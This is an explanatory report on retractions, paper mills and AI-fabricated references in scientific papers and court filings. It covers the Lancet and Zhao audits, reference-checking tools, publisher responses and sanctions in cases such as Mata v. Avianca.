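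Indexes such as Web of Science and Scopus can go further and drop a whole journal. Many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals. Each index drops about a hundred journals a year, but about ten times as many publish suspected paper-mill products. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, an Indian business that guaranteed publication in journals listed on its website. When Scopus dropped several of these journals, ARDA replaced them with others. Its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

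### Suspect papers are growing faster than retractions

To measure the problem, Richardson and colleagues merged dozens of experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products. The experts had searched, by hand and with software, for features that unrelated papers shouldn't share. One program looks for "tortured phrases", odd synonyms such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" that result when a machine rewords a text to get past a plagiarism checker. The merged list had 32,786 papers.

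The number of suspect papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all papers. Papers with PubPeer comments doubled every 3.6 years, so the volunteers weren't keeping up either. Dividing the first two trends shows how fast journals are falling behind. After t years:

**retractions ÷ suspect papers = starting ratio × 2^(t/3.3) ÷ 2^(t/1.5) = starting ratio × (1/2)^(t/2.75)**

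The ratio of retractions to suspect papers halves about every 2.75 years. If the two numbers started equal, there would be one retraction for every four suspect papers after five and a half years. Even then, journals would retract a quarter of the suspect papers only if they retracted nothing else. Suspect papers already outnumbered retractions when the study came out. Luis Amaral, who co-wrote it, compared fighting publication fraud to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon" in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*.

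The team found 29,956 of the suspect papers in OpenAlex, a large open index, and journals had retracted 8,589 of them, or 28.7%. The team expects the eventual share to be lower, at about 25%, presumably because newer papers, which journals have retracted less often, make up a growing part of the total. Even 25% may be optimistic, since the share would soon fall below that if the halving continued.

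The list of suspect papers is the weak point in this evidence because it includes only papers that somebody has found suspicious, and it is biased towards the fields and years that sleuths have searched. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread and that only its detection has grown. In that case, the 1.5-year doubling time would measure how quickly people are finding bad papers, and the number of new ones might be growing much more slowly. Journals would still face a growing backlog of reported papers. The 28.7% figure is less sensitive to this problem than the doubling time because it requires no assumption about how many suspect papers remain undetected.

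Journals must have retracted a smaller share of all paper-mill papers, including those not yet identified. The team estimated that there may be 100 times as many as it had identified, according to The New York Times (2025), which would mean more than three million. Even if every retraction in the Retraction Watch database had concerned a paper mill, journals would have retracted under 2% of them. An extrapolation that large deserves little confidence, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the share would still be under 20%.

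Most of these papers date from before capable chatbots, and the data end in early 2024, so the doubling time is evidence about template-based fraud, not a measure of what AI has added. In *Confronting the inevitable*, a published reply to the study, Singer (2025) expects AI to push the cost of producing a fake paper towards zero while peer review stays expensive, but also thinks machines can help with detection. Oransky told Bradford that the pressure to publish was the kindling, paper mills were the gasoline and AI is an accelerant.

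### Why recent years look clean

Oppenlaender calculated how long retractions take at each publisher, counting from the day the paper came out.

| Publisher | Median lag in days | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 17.7 |
| ACM | 189 | 5.7 |
| Hindawi | 480 | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 9.1 |
| IOS Press | 651 | 283.8 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 6.5 |
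| SAGE | 818 | 5.5 |
| Wiley | 940 | 6.2 |
| PLOS | 1,568 | 26.8 |

The lag is a poor measure of a publisher's diligence, partly because it includes the time before anyone complained. A publisher could meet the National Academies' 25-week target every time and still have a median lag of several years. A long lag can also mean that a publisher is still willing to investigate old papers. PLOS is the slowest of the ten, but it retracts more of its papers than any publisher except Hindawi and IOS Press, which both had mass retractions. PLOS and SAGE also make more use of expressions of concern, which warn readers sooner. These make up 15% of PLOS's entries in the database and 27% of SAGE's, but almost none of IEEE's.

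Oppenlaender takes IEEE's 41 days as evidence that large-scale retraction need not be slow. But 98% of IEEE's retractions are of conference papers, and 9,526 of its 10,094 notices give little or no information about the reason. It is hard to say whether IEEE investigates quickly or has mostly withdrawn conference papers in bulk soon after publishing them. Other publishers also write vague notices, partly because they fear being sued.

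Long lags before retraction make recent papers look better than they are. A PLOS paper from January 2024 was less than three years old in December 2026, while the publisher's median lag is 4.3 years. If PLOS keeps its past pace, more than half of the retractions for that month's papers are still to come. Zhou and colleagues found that in every field, retraction rates fall for papers published after 2022, and they warn against reading this as an improvement. The rates for older papers also keep rising. A 2024 analysis they cite found 1.7 retractions per 10,000 papers in physics and 17.4 in electrical engineering and computer science, about half their own figures for the same fields.

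The drop in retraction notices since 2023 needs a different explanation, because each notice is counted in the year a journal issues it. The end of the wave of Hindawi retractions probably accounts for most of the decline. Saturation could produce a similar drop, and the totals alone aren't enough to rule it out.

*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* examined 3,974 retractions linked to computer-generated content. The median time to retraction was about 600 days in countries such as China and India, and over 1,300 days in the United States and Japan, where manipulated images and data were more common. Machine-written papers may be easier to catch. But papers made with recent AI tools have not been around long enough for slow retractions to show up, so the first ones journals retract will always appear to have been caught quickly.

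### What a rising rate means

Oransky thinks the increase in retractions is good news because it means "the record is being cleaned up". He compares it to cancer screening. A disease that nobody screens for seems rare until the late-stage cases reach a doctor, and science now has many more tests and people running them. Byrne also sees the increase as positive because it may show a greater commitment to removing faulty work. Both believe journals should retract more.

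Others take the increase as a sign that misconduct is becoming more common. Bradford cites two reviews, from 2009 and 2021, that put the rate of serious misconduct at 1.97% and 2.9%. The difference is small, and the reviews did not count exactly the same offences, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The growth of paper mills is a better argument. They have become a large business, and closer scrutiny alone would not explain journals in which a third of the papers on some topic were fake.

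Fanelli's 2013 defence of rising retractions is also less convincing now, because it relied on the number of retractions per retracting journal staying steady, and mass retractions have ended that. A greater willingness to retract does not fully explain why a journal would withdraw hundreds of papers in a day.

Richardson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scrutiny and fraud on retractions by comparing six closely related fields of RNA biology. They used errata as a baseline for how often people revisit the literature. About 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in each field had errata, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to peaks of about 4% for research on long noncoding RNAs and on microRNAs in cancer. If scrutiny alone explained the difference, errata rates should have varied in the same way.

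The comparison is good evidence that some fields contain more fraud, but it isn't conclusive, because authors who fix a mislabelled figure and sleuths who hunt for paper mills are looking for different things. Sleuths have also searched some fields, including cancer biology, much harder than others. More fraud and better detection have probably both contributed to the rise, and they reinforce each other, since a field full of copied papers gives sleuths more to find and a reason to keep looking.

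A low rate is just as ambiguous. A journal that never investigates its papers has no retractions, so a ranking by retraction rate would place it above one that had cleaned up thoroughly. ACM, whose digital library opened in 1997, has no recorded retraction before 2020. By contrast, an internal audit at the journal Heliyon led to more than 650 retractions and over 1,000 notices in all, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*. The audit raised Heliyon's retraction rate even though its papers had not become any worse. In RNA biology, some journals have retracted more than 10% of their papers on long noncoding RNAs or on microRNAs and cancer, while others have retracted almost none on the same subjects. Better screening may explain some of the low rates, but probably not all of them.

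Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies publishing, doubts that retractions achieve much. He told Bradford that scientists move on from bad studies, and compared retracting papers one by one to playing whack-a-mole on a molehill the size of Mount Everest. He would rather reduce the pressure to publish and attach an editorial note of concern to fraudulent papers. But many retracted papers are still cited, so scientists don't always move on. A note might be quicker to issue than a retraction, but someone would still have to read the complaint and decide whether it was right.

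## References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references, which cite works that nobody wrote, are unusually easy to count because a reader usually needs only a search engine to find out whether a cited paper exists. Judging whether a scientific image is fraudulent takes an expert and often the authors' original data. For most kinds of error, the public sees only the corrections. With fabricated references, an outsider can also compare the number of errors with what publishers have done about them, and so estimate correction coverage directly.

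Aaron Tay, head of data services at a Singapore university library, explains that a chatbot without a search tool puts together a plausible title, authors and journal from patterns in its training data instead of looking references up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Authors may catch many of these before they publish, so the experiments don't measure how many reach print. Researchers tried to measure that in two large audits from May 2026.

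### A count in biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the first audit as a letter in The Lancet. Their program scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, dating from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an ID number from PubMed, the main index of medical literature.

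The program looked up each number and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. It counted the reference as fabricated only if the title appeared in none of them, since a title found elsewhere meant that just the number was wrong. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the system's precision as 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was probably real.

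The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing, part of Topaz's own university, gives that total in *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, and a second university on the team gives the same one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, which looks like a transposition of two digits.

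| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Such papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| 2026, first seven weeks | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The 12-fold increase cited in most reports of the audit refers to the last column and runs to the end of 2025. The number of affected papers grew about tenfold by early 2026. The figures differ because the average affected paper contained about 1.6 invented references in 2026, up from little more than one in 2023.

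By the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and taken no action on the other 98.4%. Correction coverage was therefore at most 1.6%, close to the share of flawed newspaper stories that Maier found corrected. It may have been zero, since Topaz said that none of the mistakes had been corrected or retracted, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Both statements can be true if the notices on those 45 papers were about something else, but none of the reports explains the difference.

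The 1.6% partly reflects timing. If the archive grew at a steady pace, about three quarters of the affected papers had come out since the start of 2025. Most large publishers take well over a year to retract a paper, so coverage will probably rise. But many publishers may not have known about these references, since nobody had searched for them systematically before.

The audit almost certainly missed most fabricated references in the papers it covered. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the program could catch it only if the reference carried a real paper's number by mistake. The audit excluded the 28.5 million references without a number, which probably include most of the fakes. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report ran a cruder search for reference lists that named "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors, and found more than 300 suspicious articles. Topaz's team tested how many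 of the references it flagged were fake, but not how many fakes it had missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the letter gave too few details of how the AI worked.

The audit also cannot show how the fabricated references got into the papers. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, all tailored to its narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Two authors shared 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated fashionable subjects, which suggests a paper mill. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles, which is worrying because doctors and the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on reviews. Some systematic reviews already cite invented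 papers.

### A much larger estimate

Zhao and colleagues checked a broader set of references, 111 million from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The archives were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The team searched for every title instead of relying on identifying numbers.

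The first search matched 95.1% of the references. The team then set aside web pages and other non-academic sources and repaired titles that software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. They found some of those on Google Scholar. Obscure journals and garbled titles had produced unmatched references long before chatbots, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, so the team counted only the excess above that rate as hallucinated.

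| Archive | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August 2025. The team estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for the whole year by assuming that the trends continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, and that part is based on a random sample of 10% of its recent papers.

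These references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. Authors who included such references tended to have published much less than their peers before 2023, and to work alone or in small teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice an invented title.

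Zhao and colleagues also measured how well arXiv moderation and peer review catch hallucinated references. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, and hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts they had rejected as in those they had accepted. Moderators still let through 78.8% of all the hallucinated references submitted, because they accept far more papers than they reject and don't set out to check reference lists. Peer review also missed most hallucinated references. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to the versions that journals later published, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

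### Why the totals differ

The second audit estimated about 36 times as many fabricated references in one year as the first found in just over three years. Its wider range of subjects explains only part of the gap, since its estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the Lancet total. Rates are a fairer comparison, and Topaz's figure for late 2025 works out to about 0.013% of the references his program checked, while the estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

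Different methods probably explain most of this. Topaz counted only individual references that had a PubMed number and failed every test. Zhao's team estimated a total for all academic references without identifying individual fakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) presents the two designs side by side. Neither is clearly wrong, but Topaz's count is best read as a minimum.

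The second estimate could be too high if something other than AI has increased the number of unmatched references since 2022. For example, papers from 2025 cite some recent work that databases may not have indexed yet, whereas the work cited in 2020 has had years to be indexed. The Google Scholar search should have caught much of that recent work, but perhaps not all. Hand counts are a useful check on both audits and show how easily a program can mistake real references for fabricated ones.

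### When the detector is at fault

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter, who teaches information systems at a Turkish university, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter went back to the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdrew the finding ten months after the first version.

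The main fault was in how the software read references from PDF files. A reference often gives a DOI, a permanent identifier for an online document, followed by a web link. When the software lost the space between them, it read both as one long identifier, which didn't work, and labelled the reference a hallucination. It also treated fragments of tables as references. Of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms, 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists, and none of the others turned out to be fabricated.

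For the second attempt, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' source files and checked doubtful cases by hand. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The first program had missed all 13, nine of which were in papers from which it had failed to extract any references. It had also wrongly flagged hundreds of real papers as fabricated.

Errors in reading PDFs don't invalidate the two large audits. Topaz's program worked from structured data, not PDFs. Zhao's team did use PDFs for about 39% of arXiv papers, but these errors would have been just as common before 2022, so subtracting the earlier rate should remove most of them. İlter's first version had no earlier rate to subtract.

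The corrected rate is about a third of Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv, even though it comes from papers about language models, which seem likely to contain AI-written references. The sample is small, and 11 of the 13 fakes came from two papers, so one more careless author could have changed the result considerably. Zhao's estimate may be a few times too high, but the Lancet count still looks much too low.

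Other hand counts confirm that the problem is growing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found 3 at a large conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 at the 2026 edition, where they affected 2.3% of papers. They also examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the database of ACM, which publishes these papers. In 229 cases, the largest group, the printed reference was correct and the database was wrong.

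### What checking tools catch

Authors and journals can now use several programs that check reference lists automatically. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 faulty, either because the work didn't exist or because details such as the authors or DOI were wrong.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
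|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools missed very little, but about half of their warnings were false. That share would be far higher in ordinary papers, which contain far fewer faulty references than this test, where nearly a third were faulty. Suppose a journal ran Hallucinator on 10,000 references, of which 0.27% were fabricated, Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central. At the rates in the test, the tool would catch about 24 of the 27 fakes and flag about 3,900 sound references. An editor would have to check more than 160 warnings to find each fake.

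Three documents are too few to take those rates literally, and better systems exist. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers with a simple title search and confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them, or one in ten. They also found that the number of flagged references in a paper helps show which papers to check first. When the search flagged only one reference, it was invented 5% of the time, but 59 of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references contained a fake. An editor who checked only those 77 would spend little time on false alarms but would find just a fifth of the 295 affected papers, since most had only one or two flagged references.

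Some fakes can pass an automatic check. Nine of İlter's 13 were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real ones. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would find a paper that seemed to confirm the reference. İlter's first automatic pass missed eight of the 13 because their titles resembled those of real works.

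Checking may also get harder as fakes spread. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it consistently, so a fake that enough authors copied would pass.

False positives are less of a burden before publication, when a journal can ask the author for a link to each doubtful source. Topaz's team recommends checking references at submission, before peer review. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of suspect references. PLOS was still exploring its options. The Science family of journals already uses automated tools and had found no fabricated references in its published papers, according to a STAT report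 quoted in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?") by 李 and 梅 (2026). Badalova and Mayr note that the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics checked final versions in 2026 and found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

### What publishers have done since

No one seems to have repeated the Lancet count of publisher action, so it isn't clear whether publishers now act on more than 1.6% of affected papers. Journals do sometimes act. 李 and 梅 describe a paper on fertility in Hong Kong that a journal retracted in December 2025, two months after publication, after its senior author asked it to. The Journal of Medical Ethics took eight months to retract a paper by an American high-school student, and PNAS took nine months to retract a commentary on the ageing brain.

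Taylor & Francis took six months to deal with fake references in an editorial about academic freedom in one of its education journals. The journal's editors had written the editorial and could not explain how the references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

In another case, a paper in the DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences, whose editor-in-chief was the paper's last author, criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer users reported that five of the paper's references didn't appear to exist, including an article supposedly by Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch. Springer Nature flagged the paper the same month, but a year later the journal still hadn't updated it, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

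These cases made the news, and they were probably handled faster than most. Many fake references are found only when a reader happens to look one up. An ecologist did so in September 2026 with a book chapter from 2024, and Wiley opened an investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026). The ecologist asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors. Tips about fake references "have skyrocketed this year", according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), and someone has to check each one.

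### Retract or correct?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading American medical journals, wrote a commentary to accompany the Lancet audit. They want journals to retract every paper that contains a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors take responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and that the threat of retraction might make authors check their references.

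David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper over an invented reference depends on how the paper uses it. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as in the one where 18 of the 30 references were invented. He thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. He believes many invented references are honest mistakes by authors who didn't check an AI tool's output.

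Several readers of that report found this far too lenient. One wrote that a fabricated reference proves the authors never read the work they cite. That is usually true, but the PNAS commentary is an exception. According to 李 and 梅, its authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. The authors had apparently started from real papers, and Copilot replaced most of them with fictional ones. PNAS retracted the commentary anyway, partly because it also contained an AI-generated figure, which the journal's rules forbid.

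Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for a related reason. An author may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI. This is careless but common. In a survey Tay mentions, 41.5% of 97 researchers copied ready-made entries into their reference lists without checking them. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, pointed out that misconduct requires intent, which is for an author's institution to judge.

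A rule of automatic retraction is simple to apply, because an editor needs to establish only that the cited work doesn't exist. But it would greatly increase the number of retractions. The papers in the Lancet audit alone would add about 2,800 to the 9,000 or so notices that journals issued in 2025. Badalova and Mayr cite a Nature analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references, more than journals have ever retracted in a year.

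Resnik's and Topaz's approach would lead to far fewer retractions, but someone who understands the subject would have to read each paper and decide how much the reference matters. That seems fairer, particularly while one accusation in eleven may be false. A fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked the list, but much weaker evidence that the results are wrong. Bauchner and Rivara's case for deterrence is also less persuasive when publishers act on fewer than 2% of affected papers. An automatic check at submission would give authors a stronger reason to be careful, since nearly all of them would face it.

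### Real papers that don't support the claim

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet analysis "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't. He thinks AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, are a bigger problem. "We are far from being able to even detect them," he told Retraction Watch.

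Zhao and colleagues concede that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A database lookup can't find these citations, and two competent people who read the cited paper may disagree about whether it supports the claim. Authors also misrepresented their sources long before AI, so it is hard to say how much of the problem is new.

Better AI tools may reduce faulty references faster than they reduce claims that the cited source doesn't support. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test in which models answered research questions with and without web search. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's share of faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7%, and its share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures with search were 6.4% and 51.6%. Newer models have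 replaced both and probably do better on each measure.

If the gap between the two persists, fabricated references will become rare in new papers while unsupported claims remain common. Outsiders can count the fabricated references but not the unsupported claims, so a falling count would make reference lists look more trustworthy than they are. Fabricated references already in print would stay there until somebody removed them, since that contamination, as Topaz put it, "does not go away when the AI gets better".

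## Court sanctions for invented citations

Courts ought to catch invented sources more reliably than journals do. In a lawsuit, each side pays a lawyer to look for weaknesses in the other's filings, and a judge has to read a filing before ruling on it. A named person also signs each filing and answers for its contents. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the signer responsible even if software wrote the text.

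Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. The claimant's lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal database, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to the entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, Castel punished them less for the first mistake than for standing by it.

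Later cases follow much the same steps. The opponent, the judge or a law clerk looks for a cited case and can't find it. The court usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why the court shouldn't punish them. The judge reads the explanation and sometimes holds a hearing. The outcome can be a warning, a fine, an order to pay the opponent's legal fees, the loss of the case or a referral to the body that disciplines lawyers.

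An honest answer at the second step can reduce the sanction. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes several orders on this point. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less on someone more forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche (2026), another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Garner, who writes on legal language for the ABA Journal, says they had repeatedly denied using AI.

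The filer's own correction can be faulty too. In an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly established, and the judge called it a cover-up. A Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but kept the false law, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). Masnick reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that had more of them. An Alabama lawyer promised a court that it wouldn't happen again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American.

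### Counting the cases

The database has grown quickly since Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 because there was so little data on the problem.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

About 90% of the 712 decisions in the December count were from 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

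The number of cases per quarter is more useful than a running total, which can only go up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Cases appear to be declining, and Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models.

The decline may be partly due to late entries. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database had only 712 cases in December 2025, so about a quarter of the older decisions were still missing then, including some that courts hadn't yet issued. If the third-quarter count is equally incomplete, the true number is about 500 and there has been no decline. Counting the same quarters again in mid-2027 should show whether the decline is real.

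Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI system had made up, and discussed AI in more than a passing reference. Charlotin makes a few exceptions for cases where a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, and describes these as a judgement call. The database therefore misses fake citations that nobody looked up, cases that settled before the judge wrote anything, and fakes that a judge noticed but ignored without comment. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

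One entry shows how easily a court can leave the question open. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the judge warned a man who was representing himself, without establishing whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a checking program and found at least two fakes. (Charlotin developed that program and offers demonstrations of it, so there is some commercial interest here.)

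National trackers use different rules. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed incidents and that a listing doesn't prove anyone used AI.

### Who gets caught, and what happens to them

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Lee's British collection is similar, with 64% self-represented, 18% lawyers, and the rest mixed or unclear. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Large firms can afford better databases and more checking, though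 they may also be quicker to withdraw a bad filing before a judge writes about it.

Charlotin's main categories of error are fabricated cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that don't support the point. Among 50 decisions in the database from two weeks of January 2026, 47 involved something fabricated, 17 a misrepresented source and ten a false quotation, and many involved more than one type. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in the whole database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't say. As with scientific references, the true share is probably higher because these errors are harder to spot.

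Penalties are usually light. These are the outcomes in the same 50 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Warning | 21 |
| Order to pay money | 5 |
| Order to show cause, with no final result yet | 4 |
| Other, such as dismissal, a struck filing or a referral to the bar | 11 |
| None recorded | 9 |

Judges were gentler with people who had no lawyer. Of these 28 people, 16 got a warning, compared with five of the 21 lawyers. The remaining one of the 50 cases involved a prosecutor. One lawyer had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the judge declined to punish an honest mistake.

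Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases, and a professional sanction for 116. The median payment was $3,000, and 69 were for $5,000 or more. The largest was $110,204, in Couvrette. These figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees, and some of the largest sums are fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000, and that the judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

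### The ones nobody catches

Opposing lawyers catch invented citations less reliably than the design of a lawsuit suggests. A lawyer who can win on another point has little reason to look up every case in the other side's brief, and the client may not want to pay for it. In one federal appeal, Perez-Castillo v. Blanche, about half of the cases in a brief didn't exist or carried the wrong court's name. The court found the errors itself and fined the lawyer $5,000. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. A California appeals court raised the same question after finding that nearly every legal quotation in a brief was false.

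The check also fails if neither side reads the cases. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a judge removed both sides' lawyers over their use of AI.

However, an opponent with no legal training can sometimes catch fabrications. *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (2026) describes a retired Air Force colonel who sued over his health coverage. When he read the Justice Department's brief, the quotations didn't sound to him like the law, so he checked them. He found fabricated quotations, as well as regulations that didn't contain the words attributed to them.

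Nobody knows how many invented citations go undetected. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares roughly 955 documented American cases with about 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, adds that the count includes only the errors that somebody caught. Like any correction rate, this one doesn't show what share of the errors was caught. If one lawsuit in 1,000 contained an invented citation, there would be 40,000 such lawsuits, and the courts would have dealt with about 2% of them. If the true figure were one in 20,000, they would have dealt with nearly half.

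Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be right, but the database can't show it.

An audit of a random sample of filings would give a much better answer, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest research addresses other questions. Researchers at Stanford looked for signs of AI drafting in county court complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, but didn't check whether the citations were real. At Princeton, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson ran a checking program on excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT. Their *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports more than ten genuine citation errors by human authors. An audit would also need a baseline like this, because a wrong page number in a 2026 brief isn't necessarily an AI error. Running the same kind of check on a few hundred randomly chosen briefs from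 2026, then verifying the results by hand, would improve our understanding of coverage more than adding another thousand entries to the database.

### What it takes to disprove one citation

An AI system can produce a fake citation in a second. To disprove it, the opponent first looks up the volume and page number. If a different case is printed there, the number may be wrong, so the opponent then searches for the case name. If that finds nothing, the decision may still exist in a database that the opponent doesn't subscribe to.

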